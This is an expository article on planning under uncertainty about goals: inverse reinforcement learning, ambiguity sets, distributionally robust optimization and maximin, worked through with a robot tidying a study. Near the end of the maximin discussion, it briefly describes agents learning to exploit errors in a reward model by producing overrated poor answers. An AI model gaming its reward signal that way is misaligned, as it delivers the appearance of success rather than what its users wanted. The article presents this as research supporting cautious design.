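# Ambiguity sets and distributionally robust planning for agents uncertain about their goals

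## What it means to be uncertain about a goal

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning that deals with agents acting over many steps, such as a robot moving through a building. The agent chooses between courses of action using a reward function, a rule that assigns a number to each situation and action, with higher numbers for better ones. Engineers can sometimes write this rule by hand, but for many tasks nobody knows how, and the agent has to learn it from people, who give instructions, demonstrate the task or pick the better of two behaviours. This evidence usually fits many reward functions equally well. An agent that pursues only one of them may do badly by the standard its users had in mind.

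Robust planning is a family of methods for agents that are uncertain about their goals. The agent keeps a set of candidate reward functions, or a set of probability distributions over them, and judges every plan against the whole set, which researchers call an ambiguity set. Distributionally robust optimization is the version that chooses the plan whose lowest expected value across the distributions in the set is highest. Simpler methods instead pick one best guess about the goal or average over the possibilities.

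### Plans and their values

The standard model of acting over time is the Markov decision process (MDP). It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability of each next state given the current state and action, a distribution over starting states, a reward function r(s, a), and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. A policy, or plan, is a rule for choosing an action in each state, possibly at random. Its value is the expected sum of the rewards the agent collects, with a reward t steps ahead multiplied by γᵗ. An optimal policy is one with the highest value.

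A policy's occupancy measure records how often the policy visits each pair of a state and an action. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, define it as

d(s, a) = (1 − γ) Σₜ γᵗ P(sₜ = s, aₜ = a),

where the factor 1 − γ makes all the entries add up to one. *The Geometry of Nonlinear Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes the entries as relative frequencies of visits, discounted by how far in the future the visits lie.

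The expected discounted reward is a sum over time steps. Grouping its terms by state-action pair instead of by time gives

Σₜ γᵗ E[r(sₜ, aₜ)] = Σ r(s, a) Σₜ γᵗ P(sₜ = s, aₜ = a) = (d · r) / (1 − γ),

with the outer sum in the middle running over all pairs (s, a). The expression d · r is a dot product: multiply each entry of the occupancy measure by the reward for the same pair, and add the results. The factor 1/(1 − γ) is the same for every policy and never changes which one is best, so it is convenient to drop it and call d · r the value.

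Suppose a robot starts in a hall, enters a study at its first step and tidies there forever, with γ = 0.5. Its occupancy measure assigns 0.5 to entering from the hall and 0.5 to tidying in the study. If entering earns 0 and tidying earns 4, the policy's value is 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 4 = 2. Under another reward function, where tidying earns −1 instead, its value is −0.5. Calculating this second value doesn't require simulating the robot again, which is useful when there are many candidate objectives to check.

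Expected value therefore depends on a policy only through its occupancy measure. *Priced Motion Through Optimal Faces* (2026) describes this geometrically, treating two policies with the same occupancy measure as a single point. With finitely many states and actions, the attainable points form a convex polytope, a solid with flat sides, and planning for a known reward function means finding a point in it where d · r is largest. Points between two plans are also attainable. An agent that tosses a fair coin at the start to choose between two plans has the average of their occupancy measures, and so the average of their values under every reward function.

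### Why the data leave several objectives open

Inverse reinforcement learning is the problem of inferring the reward function behind observed behaviour. Ng and Russell's *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000) begins by characterizing all the reward functions for which a given policy is optimal, a set that is rarely small. The set always includes constant rewards, which are the same for every action in every state. These are useless because they make every policy optimal and so fit any demonstration. Kim and colleagues count them among the degenerate solutions that a learner has to guard against.

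More sensible reward functions can also fit the same behaviour. Ramachandran and Amir (2007), in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give an example of a four-state MDP in which the demonstrator keeps returning to state s1. The demonstrator's action there leads back to s1 with probability 0.4, and to s2 or s3 with probability 0.3 each. A high reward at s1, s2 or s3 would explain this behaviour, since the demonstrator reaches s2 and s3 through s1.

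More data need not settle the matter. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, treat a source of data as a function that takes in the true reward function and gives out observations. When two reward functions produce the same observations, no quantity of data from that source can separate them, and the reward function is only partially identifiable. This may be harmless. If every reward function that fits the data has the same optimal policies, an agent can plan with any of them. For most of the data sources that Skalse and colleagues studied, the remaining ambiguity is of this harmless kind, provided the agent only wants an optimal policy for the environment in which the data arose. (Noiseless comparisons are an exception, because they reveal the order of outcomes and nothing about how much better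 one is than another.)

The proviso about the environment matters a great deal. Consider a demonstrator who crosses a bare room to a desk by the shortest route, four squares long. Two reward functions explain this:

- The first, "speed", gives −1 for every square crossed.
- The second, "spare the carpet", gives −1 for every bare square and −5 for every carpeted one.

In a room without carpet, the two reward functions give the same score to every possible route, so no number of demonstrations, comparisons or corrections in that room can tell them apart. In a second room, the straight route has two bare squares and two carpeted ones, and a detour has six bare squares. Without discounting, the reward function for speed gives the straight route −4 and the detour −6, while the one for sparing the carpet gives them −12 and −6. The two functions now favour different routes, and the demonstration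 does not help the agent choose between them.

*Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (Larian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) includes a theorem about rewards that are weighted sums of features, such as the number of carpeted squares. If routes in one environment never differ in some combination of features, but routes in a second environment can, then even unlimited ideal feedback in the first leaves some wrong reward functions that feedback in the second would rule out. The paper illustrates this with two small grids of white and grey cells that have the same true reward function but different layouts. Teaching in one layout yields a reward function that works in both, while teaching in the other leaves candidates that can fail when the agent moves to the first. Teaching an agent in varied environments can therefore be more useful than further teaching in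 one.

Skalse and colleagues prove a more pessimistic result for reward functions that may depend on the next state as well as the current state and action. Wherever the new environment's transition probabilities differ from the old ones, a learned reward function can fit many common kinds of data perfectly and still assign any expected reward. Rewards that depend only on the current state and action are not this unconstrained, so the result is better read as a warning about how little the data may guarantee than as a prediction of typical failures.

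All this assumes that the learner knows how the demonstrator turns goals into behaviour, but people are forgetful, biased and sometimes clumsy. *Supervised Reward Inference* (Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier work by Armstrong and Mindermann showing that many pairings of a reward function with a way of planning can explain the same actions. For example, a planner that maximises a reward function would behave identically to one that minimises the negative of that function.

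Limited data and chance in training can also leave a goal uncertain. In *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2025) trained ten reward models, which are networks that score a language model's answers, on the same preference data with the same settings. The models' scores for a single answer about who created Superman varied widely. Some of that spread may be harmless, since a model that learns only from comparisons between answers to the same prompt can shift all its scores for that prompt by a constant without changing which answers it prefers. But where the models disagree about which answer is better, systems trained on different models will learn different behaviour.

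### Picking one candidate or averaging

The simplest response is to choose one reward function that fits and plan as if it were true. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, call this a best-case method, because it works if the choice happens to be right. In the second room, an agent that had chosen a reward function for speed would walk over the carpet, and its calculations would not account for another explanation that fitted equally well.

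The alternative is to spread belief over the candidates. In the Bayesian approach of Ramachandran and Amir, the agent starts with a prior distribution over reward functions and raises the probability of those under which the demonstrator's actions would have been good, which produces a posterior distribution. The agent could still plan with only the most probable reward function, the maximum a posteriori (MAP) estimate, but Ramachandran and Amir point out that a posterior over rewards typically has several peaks, and the highest may represent the whole distribution poorly. Maximizing expected value over the full distribution seems to use more of what the agent knows.

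It uses less than one might think. For a fixed policy with occupancy measure d, the expected value over uncertain reward functions is

E[d · r] = d · E[r],

because a dot product is linear in r. The right-hand side contains only the average reward function, E[r]. An agent that maximizes expected value can therefore replace its entire distribution by one reward function, the mean, and plan as though it were certain. Ramachandran and Amir proved this in their original paper. *Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) uses the same linearity to show that the resulting policy also minimizes the expected shortfall from the best policy: the value of the best policy for each candidate is a fixed benchmark that the agent's choice cannot alter. With equal belief in the two reward functions of the carpet case, the average gives −1 for a bare square and −3 for a carpeted one. The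 straight route then scores −8 and the detour −6, and the agent goes round.

The averaging agent does better than the one that picked speed, but its good behaviour depends on the weights, which are hard to set neutrally. Lazzati and Metelli show that a natural choice, treating all reward functions with entries between −1 and 1 as equally likely, favours policies that are optimal under more of those functions. They construct a prior that avoids this bias in the environment of the demonstration. If the demonstrator always acts optimally and never at random, the average reward function under this prior is, up to scale, 1 for the action the demonstrator took in each visited state and 0 for every other action there. An agent planning with it tries to repeat the demonstrated actions as far as the new environment allows.

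Javed, Brown and colleagues (2021) observe in *Policy Gradient Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* that Bayesian methods usually learn a distribution over reward functions and then optimize either the mean reward function or the most probable one.

### Five plans for tidying a study

For example, a person asks a robot to tidy their study and then goes out. Everything the robot has learned about tidying is consistent with two objectives. Objective 1 scores the amount of clear floor space, and objective 2 scores the order of the papers. The table gives the value of each of the robot's five plans under each objective, which is the dot product of the plan's occupancy measure and the objective's reward function.

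| Plan | Objective 1 (floor space) | Objective 2 (order of papers) | Average with equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: box everything | 10 | 0 | 5 |
| B: sort the papers | 0 | 6 | 3 |
| C: tidy the edges | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| D: dust only | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| E: box everything carelessly | 9 | −1 | 4 |

With equal weights, the averaging robot chooses A and boxes everything. If it gives objective 1 a probability p, A is worth 10p and B is worth 6(1 − p), so the robot switches to sorting the papers once p falls below 3/8. The better of these two options is worth least at p = 3/8, where both are worth 3.75. That is still more than C's 3, so no choice of weights would lead the robot to tidy the edges.

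The calculation also relies on scoring both objectives on a common scale, and giving them equal weight means little until that scale is fixed. Doubling every score under objective 2 doesn't change how that objective ranks the plans, but it raises B's average to 6, so the robot chooses to sort the papers.

Once the weights and units are fixed, the spread of an action's values across the objectives has no effect on what the robot does. If A's values change from (10, 0) to (1000, −990), boxing everything becomes extremely good by one objective and extremely bad by the other, but the average is still 5 and the robot still chooses A.

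The argument from linearity depends on the robot following the same policy whichever objective is correct. If the robot can learn or ask before committing itself, it can vary its behaviour with the answer, and the spread matters. With the original values and equal weights, a robot that could find out the owner's objective without losing any reward would choose A half the time and B the other half, for an expected value of (10 + 6)/2 = 8 instead of 5. A robot already certain of the average reward function would gain nothing by asking. *Scalable Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2021) accordingly recommends using a measure of uncertainty to identify where more demonstrations are needed. *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) describes a learner that asks the expert for demonstrations in the states where its posterior is most uncertain.

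## Ambiguity sets: which objectives the data leave open

An agent that must commit to a plan before it can ask more questions needs a way to represent what it does not know about the goal. Researchers use the four objects in this table for this, and often call more than one of them an "ambiguity set".

| Object | What it contains | Example for the study |
|---|---|---|
| Feasible set | Every objective that is consistent with the data | Objectives 1 and 2 |
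| Ball around a learned objective | Every objective within a chosen distance of one estimate | All objectives whose rewards differ from those of objective 1 by at most 0.5 |
| Bayesian posterior | One probability distribution over objectives | Probability 0.5 on each objective |
| Credal set | A closed convex set of probability distributions over objectives | Every distribution that gives objective 1 a probability between 0.4 and 0.7 |

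A feasible set attaches no probabilities to its members. A ball is built around a single estimate, such as the scores of a reward model, on the assumption that the truth is nearby. The two sets can differ greatly. In the bare room of the previous section, the demonstrations left the reward for crossing carpet open. A ball that lets each reward in the "speed" function move by up to 2 would exclude "spare the carpet", where a carpeted square earns −5 instead of −1. It would also include a function that gives +1 for every bare square, which the demonstrations rule out because a demonstrator with that goal would have wandered around instead of taking the shortest route.

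A posterior is a credal set with one member. At the other extreme, a credal set can contain every distribution over the feasible set. A plan's lower expectation is its smallest expected value under any distribution in the credal set. When the set contains every distribution, the lower expectation equals the plan's lowest value under any feasible objective, because an average cannot fall below the smallest value being averaged, and one of the distributions puts all its probability on the objective under which the plan does worst.

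### What each kind of feedback rules out

Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, treat every piece of feedback as a statement that confines the true reward function to some set. They work with a fixed number of steps instead of discounting, but the sets have the same form when d · r stands for a plan's value:

- An optimal demonstration with occupancy measure d_E leaves every r for which d_E · r ≥ d · r, for all attainable d.
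- A nearly optimal demonstration leaves every r for which d_E · r is within a tolerance t of the best attainable value. Raising t makes the set larger.
- For a noisy demonstration, the model is a person who maximizes value plus β times the entropy of their behaviour, a measure of its randomness. The feasible set contains every r for which the observed policy is the best one by that standard.
- A firm comparison, in which the person ranks one course of events at least as high as another, leaves every r that gives the first at least as high a total reward.
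- For a noisy comparison, the Bradley–Terry model says that the person prefers the first course with probability q = exp(G₁) / (exp(G₁) + exp(G₂)), where G₁ and G₂ are the two total rewards. The feasible set contains every r that yields the observed q.

Under these models, noise makes the feedback more informative, because how often a person chooses each option shows how much more they value one than another. Optimal demonstrations and firm comparisons provide only inequalities. If a person prefers the first course with probability q, the Bradley–Terry formula gives G₁ − G₂ = log(q / (1 − q)), so someone who prefers it 73% of the time values it about 1 unit more. A noisy demonstrator facing a single choice picks each action with probability proportional to exp(r/β). If they pick one action three times as often as another, its reward is higher by β log 3, or about 1.1 when β = 1. To calculate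 these differences exactly, the agent must know q and β, which in practice it has to assume or estimate.

With several pieces of feedback, the feasible set is the intersection of the individual sets, so further feedback can shrink it but never enlarge it. Suppose the study's owner says they prefer tidying the edges (plan C) to dusting (plan D). This rules out neither objective, because C scores 3 and D scores 2 under both. If the owner says they prefer sorting the papers (plan B) to dusting, objective 1 is ruled out, because it gives B a score of 0 and D a score of 2.

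General assumptions about the objective can also shrink the set. *Robust Data-Driven Quasiconcave Optimization* (Wu, Haskell and colleagues, 2025) constructs an ambiguity set of objective functions from a sample of scored outcomes. Each function must be at least as high as the recorded score at every sampled outcome, never fall when an outcome improves in every respect, and change no faster than a fixed rate. It must also value a blend of two outcomes at least as highly as the worse of the two. The limit on the rate of change lets the recorded scores constrain the objective at nearby outcomes, where it could otherwise drop steeply.

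### How informative the data are for a task

A large feasible set is not necessarily a problem, because its members may agree about the question at hand. Lazzati and Metelli measure this by describing a task as a choice of some output x, with a loss L(r, x) that the agent would suffer if r were the true reward function. They recommend the output with the smallest worst-case loss, and call that loss the uninformativeness of the feedback for the task:

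I = minₓ max_r L(r, x), with r ranging over the feasible set.

When the task is planning, the loss is the shortfall from the best plan, and the recommendation becomes the minimax regret rule, which a later section covers. A simpler task is to estimate how much better one plan is than another. If M and m are the largest and smallest differences in value that the feasible set allows, the best estimate is the midpoint (M + m)/2, and the uninformativeness is (M − m)/2. In the study, A beats D by 8 under objective 1 and loses by 2 under objective 2, so the best estimate of A's advantage is 3, which may be wrong by 5. C beats D by exactly 1 under both objectives, so the same data have an uninformativeness of zero for comparing those two plans.

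Lazzati and Metelli illustrate the method on a simulated three-lane road, where a person called Alice values passing a ball at 0.7, a square at 0.1 and a triangle at 0.2. The task was to estimate how much Alice prefers always steering right to always steering left, and the true answer was 0.39. Six pieces of feedback were consistent with any difference from −0.62 to 1.02. The method's estimate was 0.2, with a guarantee that the error was at most 0.82. An agent that picked an arbitrary feasible reward function, as most existing methods do, could have been wrong by as much as 1.64. The range includes zero, so the feedback did not settle which policy Alice prefers. When the uninformativeness is this high, the agent needs more feedback or has to accept a weaker guarantee.

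If the task is to output a reward function, the best answer may lie outside the feasible set. For example, when only two candidates remain, their midpoint minimizes the maximum distance to them, but it may not fit the data.

### Distributionally robust optimization

With a set 𝒫 of distributions over objectives, distributionally robust optimization (DRO) chooses the plan that solves

max_d min_P E[d · r], with P ranging over 𝒫 and r drawn from P.

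*Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann, 2024) describes DRO as a blend of two older methods. Stochastic programming assumes one distribution, while robust optimization assumes only a set of possible parameters and optimizes for the worst of them. The paper traces DRO to Herbert Scarf's 1958 study of how much stock a newsvendor should order when only the mean and variance of demand are known. If the ambiguity set 𝒫 contains every distribution over the set of possible parameters, DRO reduces to robust optimization.

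Ambiguity sets can also be defined over data instead of objectives. In *Robust LLM Alignment via Distributionally Robust Direct Preference Optimization*, Xu, Vemuri and colleagues (2025) define them over the data used to train a language model, which consist of prompts, pairs of answers and people's preferences between them. Sahu and Wells (2026), in *Online Distributionally Robust LLM Alignment via Regression to Relative Reward*, also aim to protect against a shift in the preferences behind such data, as when a model is deployed to people whose preferences differ from those of the people who supplied the comparisons. This problem differs from having several objectives that fit the same comparisons, though much of the same mathematics applies to both.

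*Efficient Data Fusion in Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) gives three standard families of ambiguity set, which are moment sets, φ-divergence sets (including KL and chi-square sets) and Wasserstein sets. Each reflects a different assumption about how the agent's beliefs could be wrong.

A moment set contains all distributions with certain summary statistics, such as a given mean and covariance. It suits an agent that trusts those statistics and knows nothing else about the distribution. Kuhn and colleagues point out that very different distributions can share the same moments, so these sets always include implausible members. If the set fixes the mean objective exactly, every distribution in it gives a plan the same expected value, d · E[r], so an agent that maximizes expected value gains no robustness from it. A moment set is useful to such an agent only if it leaves the mean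 uncertain, for example by confining it to an ellipsoid around an estimate.

A Kullback–Leibler (KL) set contains every distribution p whose divergence from a reference distribution q,

KL(p‖q) = Σ pᵢ log(pᵢ/qᵢ),

is at most a chosen radius. The divergence is zero when p equals q and grows as p puts more weight on objectives that q considers unlikely. If q gives an objective zero probability, so does every member of the set, which *Distributionally Robust Stochastic Optimization with Wasserstein Distance* (2016) lists as a shortcoming. A KL set therefore assumes that the list of candidates is complete and that only the weights are in doubt. *Conic Reformulations for Kullback-Leibler Divergence Constrained Distributionally Robust Optimization and Applications* (2020) proves that the largest possible divergence from q is log(1/min qᵢ). For two equally weighted objectives this is log 2, about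 0.69, and any larger radius admits every weighting.

A chi-square set measures the error by Σ (pᵢ − qᵢ)²/qᵢ and has the same limitation. A formula in the survey by Kuhn and colleagues implies that, with radius ρ, a plan's lower expectation is at least m − √(ρv), where m and v are the plan's mean and variance under q. The spread of a plan's values, which an averaging agent ignores, therefore counts against it. With equal weights, plan A has a mean of 5 and a variance of 25. A radius of 0.04 allows weights on objective 1 from 0.4 to 0.6, so A's lower expectation is 4, which equals the bound 5 − √(0.04 × 25).

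A Wasserstein set uses a distance between objectives. The Wasserstein distance between two distributions measures how much probability must move, and how far, to turn one into the other. Kuhn and colleagues compare this to reshaping a pile of sand. Probability can move to objectives that were not on the original list if they are close enough. *Distributionally Robust Optimization for Sequential Decision Making* (2018) describes the two extremes. A radius of zero leaves only the reference distribution, and a radius as large as the greatest distance between two possible scenarios gives ordinary worst-case optimization.

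Ruan, Chen and Ho (2023), in *Risk-Averse MDPs under Reward Ambiguity*, show what a Wasserstein set of radius θ does to a plan's score. If r̄ is the mean reward function under the reference distribution, the lower expectation is

d · r̄ − θ‖d‖\*,

where ‖d‖\* is the dual norm, the largest value of d · e over reward errors e of size 1. The penalty depends on how the agent measures size. Take the robot that enters the study and tidies there forever, with occupancy measure (0.5, 0.5) and value 2, and let θ = 1. If the size of an error is the sum of its absolute entries, the lower expectation is 2 − 0.5 = 1.5. With ordinary Euclidean distance it is 2 − 0.71 = 1.29. If the size is the largest entry, it is 2 − 1 = 1.

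Letting every reward be wrong independently by up to the same fixed amount leads to the same plan as trusting the estimate. The entries of every occupancy measure add up to 1, so every policy loses the same amount in the worst case and the ranking stays the same. To change behaviour, an ambiguity set has to allow larger errors for some plans than for others, as the correlation-based sets in "Robust planning and mild optimization" do.

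### A penalty in place of a radius

Instead of setting a firm limit on the KL divergence, an agent can attach a price to it. Let vᵢ be a plan's value under objective i, and score the plan by the smallest value of

Σ pᵢvᵢ + b KL(p‖q)

over all distributions p. A larger b makes departures from q more expensive, so it expresses more trust in q. This score has a closed form, a version of a result that Kuhn and colleagues credit to Donsker and Varadhan. To derive it, define

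Z = Σ qᵢ exp(−vᵢ/b) and p\*ᵢ = qᵢ exp(−vᵢ/b) / Z.

The distribution p\* shifts weight from q towards objectives under which the plan does badly. Taking logarithms gives

log(pᵢ/p\*ᵢ) = log(pᵢ/qᵢ) + vᵢ/b + log Z.

Multiplying by b pᵢ, adding over the objectives and rearranging gives

Σ pᵢvᵢ + b KL(p‖q) = −b log Z + b KL(p‖p\*).

Only the last term depends on p. It is never negative, and it is zero when p = p\*. The smallest value is therefore −b log Z, or

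−b log E[exp(−v/b)],

where the expectation uses the reference weights q. As b grows, this approaches the plan's average value, and as b shrinks to zero it approaches the plan's lowest value.

For plan A with equal weights and b = 5, the score is −5 log((exp(−2) + 1)/2), or about 2.83. The table gives the scores of all five plans.

| Plan | b = 5 | b = 10 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: box everything | 2.83 | 3.80 | 5 |
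| B: sort the papers | 2.15 | 2.56 | 3 |
| C: tidy the edges | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| D: dust only | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| E: box everything carelessly | 1.83 | 2.80 | 4 |

At b = 5 the robot tidies the edges, which no weighted average of the two objectives could make it do. At b = 10 it boxes everything. It switches between these plans at about b = 5.55. These scores assume the robot must pick one of the five plans without randomizing. If it can toss a coin to choose between A and B, it can score higher at both settings.

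If the divergence is limited to a fixed radius ρ, the lower expectation is the largest value of −b log E[exp(−v/b)] − bρ over positive b, and the maximizing b differs between plans. *On the Statistical Consistency of Risk-Sensitive Bayesian Decision-Making* (2019) notes that the radius corresponding to a given penalty also depends on the action. At b = 5, plan A's worst distribution gives objective 1 a probability of 0.12 and has a divergence of 0.33 from equal weights. C's worst distribution is the reference itself, because C scores 3 under either objective. A falls behind C once the fixed radius exceeds about 0.08, which allows the weight on objective 1 to drop below 0.3.

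### Only the average objectives matter

The previous section showed that an agent maximizing expected value can replace a distribution over objectives with its mean. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Wang, Liu and Blanchet, 2026) extends this to sets of distributions. Replacing each distribution in a set 𝒫 with its mean objective leaves a plan's expected values unchanged, so the plan's lower expectation is the smallest value of d · s, where s ranges over the mean objectives of the distributions in 𝒫. Two ambiguity sets with the same mean objectives therefore lead to the same plan, even if their distributions differ.

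Wang and colleagues use this to simplify a Wasserstein set around a reward model for a language model's answers. For each prompt, the reward function is a list of scores r̂, one for each possible answer, and the reference distribution puts all its probability on r̂. They show that the mean objectives of the distributions within Wasserstein distance δ are exactly the score lists s with ‖s − r̂‖ ≤ δ. The proof has two halves:

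- If s lies in this ball, the distribution that puts all its probability on s has mean s, and its distance from the reference is ‖s − r̂‖, which is at most δ.
- If a distribution lies within distance δ, then the norm of its average error is no larger than the average norm of its errors, and that average is at most δ. Its mean therefore lies in the ball.

When plans are judged by expected value, a ball of objectives and a Wasserstein set of distributions around the same estimate are interchangeable. In the study, a credal set that gives objective 1 a weight between 0.4 and 0.7 amounts to a line segment of reward functions, each a blend of the two objectives. This equivalence simplifies planning. It also means a detailed model of uncertainty may be wasted effort if it leaves the set of means unchanged.

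The reduction fails when the agent cares about more than expected value. Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average over the worst outcomes that make up a chosen fraction of the distribution. Suppose one robot gives the two objectives equal weight, and another is certain of their average. Both assign plan A an expected value of 5. If the fraction is one half, A's CVaR is 5 for the second robot but 0 for the first, because the worse half of the first robot's distribution is objective 2. Ruan and colleagues also study value at risk, a percentile of the plan's value. If the rewards follow a Gaussian distribution, value at risk equals the mean minus a multiple of the standard deviation, so it depends on the covariances of the rewards as well as their means.

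CVaR is nevertheless close to DRO. Kuhn and colleagues report that coherent risk measures, which include CVaR, are equivalent to worst-case expectations over particular sets of distributions. An agent that maximizes CVaR with one belief is therefore planning for the worst case over a set of reweighted beliefs, and the reduction applies to the means of the beliefs in that larger set.

The reduction also fails if the agent can learn about the objective before it commits, as the robot in the previous section could by finding out the owner's goal.

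### Choosing the size

*Tight Bayesian Ambiguity Sets for Robust MDPs* (Russel and Petrik, 2018) compares two ways to choose a radius for sets of transition probabilities, and the reasoning also applies to objectives. The first is a confidence region, which uses a statistical inequality to cover the truth with a chosen probability. In the paper's version, the radius is proportional to 1/√n for n observations, so four times as much data halves it. The second is a Bayesian credible region, the smallest set around the posterior mean that contains the required share of the posterior probability. The credible region can be much smaller if the prior is sensible.

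Suppose the robot draws on a survey of similar owners, 55 out of 100 of whom cared about floor space. Hoeffding's inequality, which bounds how far a sample average strays from the true one, gives a 95% confidence interval of 0.41 to 0.69 for the share of such owners. Rounding outwards, the robot lets the weight p on objective 1 range from 0.4 to 0.7. The plans are then worth the following amounts at the two ends:

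| Weight on objective 1 | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 4 | 3.6 | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| 0.7 | 7 | 1.8 | 3 | 2 | 6 |

Each plan's value is a straight line in p, so a plan that is best at both ends of the interval is best everywhere in between. Plan A is therefore best under every distribution in the set, and the robot can box everything without settling on a weight. If the survey had found 11 owners out of 20, the same share, the interval would have run from about 0.25 to 0.85. That interval includes weights below 3/8, where B is best, so the choice would have depended on the decision rule.

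The set needs to give a sound lower bound on the value of the chosen plan, and Russel and Petrik show that it can do so without containing the truth with high probability. Their method shapes the set around the value functions that arise in planning. In a simulation of controlling an invasive species, its bounds were almost twice as tight as those from Bayesian credible regions. No robust method in the test overestimated its plan's return, so even the tightest sets were larger than they needed to be.

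Shrinking the radius as data accumulate is appropriate when the error comes from sampling. It works poorly for goals that are only partially identifiable, since more demonstrations in the bare room would never reveal the penalty for crossing carpet. The error can also depend on what the agent does. Wang and colleagues observe that training shifts a language model towards new answers, which changes where the reward model has to extrapolate. The dynamic version of their method adjusts the radius according to how far the policy has drifted.

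If the true objective lies outside the set, the guarantees no longer hold, and one mistaken comparison can exclude it. Suppose the owner really has objective 2 but says in a hurry that they prefer dusting to sorting the papers. If the robot treats this comparison as certain, it eliminates objective 2, under which sorting scores 6 and dusting scores 2. Only objective 1 remains, so the robot boxes everything, and the owner gets 0 instead of 6. A model of noisy comparisons would have kept objective 2 as a possibility, with a lower weight.

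The true objective may also be one that nobody listed. Perhaps the owner needs to find a particular folder that evening, and boxing everything would score −20. A KL set around objectives 1 and 2 would give this goal zero probability at any radius. A Wasserstein set could include it, but only with a radius large enough to admit many other objectives. "Over-conservatism: what worst-case planning gives up" covers the drawback of such a large radius.

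## Maximin: choosing the plan with the best worst case

Maximin chooses the plan whose lowest value is highest. For a set of objectives, it solves

max_d min_r d · r, with r ranging over the set.

In the study, the lowest values of plans A to E are 0, 0, 3, 2 and −1, so the robot tidies the edges (plan C). For a credal set, the rule compares lower expectations instead. Troffaes (2007) calls this version Γ-maximin in *Decision Making under Uncertainty using Imprecise Probabilities*.

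The choice can depend on the size of the credal set. With the survey of 100 owners, plan A was best under every weighting in the set, so the robot boxes everything. With the survey of 20 owners, the weight on objective 1 could be as low as 0.25, which makes plan A worth only 2.5, so the robot tidies the edges instead, which is worth 3 under every weighting.

### The case for planning against the worst case

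The argument for maximin runs as follows:

1. The data about the goal leave a set of objectives open.
2. Nothing the agent knows justifies one particular weighting of the set.
3. Acting on the wrong objective may do severe harm.
4. The agent should therefore prefer the plan with the best guarantee.

Most kinds of feedback support the first premise, but somebody still has to choose which objectives to list, and the guarantee fails if the true one is missing, as in the example of the owner who needs a particular folder. The reply is that every method has this weakness, since an agent that trusts one best guess is also relying on a list, with only one entry.

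Many Bayesians would reject the second premise and say that an agent with no reason to favour either objective can give both equal weight. However, equal weights depend on how one counts the objectives. Suppose the robot splits objective 2 into two versions, for owners who file by date and owners who file by subject, and every plan scores the same under both. Objective 1's weight then falls from 1/2 to 1/3, which is below 3/8, so the robot switches from boxing everything to sorting the papers, although it has learned nothing about the owner. Maximin avoids this problem because a duplicate objective cannot change a plan's lowest value. *Choice under Complete Uncertainty when Outcome Spaces are State Dependent* (Puppe and Schlag, 2006) lists this property among the axioms that John Milnor used to characterize maximin, in work he had begun in *Games Against Nature* (1951). This reply to the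 Bayesians is weaker when the agent has real evidence about the weights, such as a survey, because a narrow credal set then makes better use of what the agent knows.

The third premise is false of many tasks. Suppose a sixth plan scored 1000 under objective 1 and 2.9 under objective 2. Maximin would still choose C, giving up a possible gain of 997 to avoid a possible loss of 0.1. A defender can reserve the rule for tasks in which low values are disastrous, or can soften it. Jansen, Schollmeyer and Augustin (2018), in *Quantifying Degrees of E-admissibility in Decision Making with Imprecise Probabilities*, describe a compromise due to Hodges and Lehmann, which scores a plan by

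α × (expected value under a trusted distribution) + (1 − α) × (lowest value).

With equal weights as the trusted distribution, A scores 5α and C scores 3, so the robot chooses A and boxes everything when α exceeds 0.6. This rule is still maximin, but over a smaller credal set, in which each distribution puts a share α on the trusted distribution and spreads the rest in any way. Leonid Hurwicz's rule, the subject of *Hurwicz's Criterion of Realism and decision-making under massive uncertainty* (2020), instead scores each plan by a weighted average of its best and worst values. A's best value is 10, so it beats C when the weight on the best value is above 0.3.

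The previous section's penalty on KL divergence also softens the maximin rule. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) applies this penalty to the scores that reward models give to a language model's answers. If beliefs about an answer's score are Gaussian with mean μ and variance σ², the penalized score is μ − σ²/(2β), where β is the weight on the KL penalty.

Even someone who accepts all three premises may resist the conclusion. *Why you should minimax in two player zero sum games* argues for minimax from the belief that one's opponent is rational and has opposite interests, and warns that the argument does not extend to other games. It therefore does not cover the robot, because the owner of the study is not trying to make it fail. *Ambiguity aversion in humans is a bias* similarly concludes that maximizing minimum expected utility may explain how people act but is probably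 not how they should act.

Maximin's guarantee holds whether or not there is an opponent, but this doesn't explain why a guarantee should matter more than a higher average. A better argument for maximin is that optimization can exploit errors much as an opponent would. Xu, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF*, point out that a reward model overrates some poor answers, and that an agent searching for the highest score can learn to produce those answers. The reward model's errors are then worse than a random sample of answers would suggest. This supports caution about plans that an agent found by searching hard, but applies less to a short list that a person wrote.

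### The axioms of Gilboa and Schmeidler

The best-known defence of maximin over a credal set begins with people's reactions to a puzzle by Daniel Ellsberg. Two urns each contain 100 balls, all either red or black. The first holds 50 of each colour, and the mixture in the second is unknown. A person can win $100 by correctly betting on the colour of a ball drawn from one of the urns. Many people don't mind which colour they bet on, but prefer to bet on the first urn. No single probability explains this, because red and black would both need a probability below one half in the second urn. This preference for known odds over unknown ones is called ambiguity aversion.

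Gilboa and Schmeidler's *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior* (1986, journal version 1989) explains the pattern by supposing that people hold a set of distributions and judge a bet by its lowest expected utility across that set. If someone thinks the chance of black in the second urn lies between 0.3 and 0.7, and utility is proportional to money, then a bet on either colour has a lowest expected value of $30, compared with $50 for the first urn.

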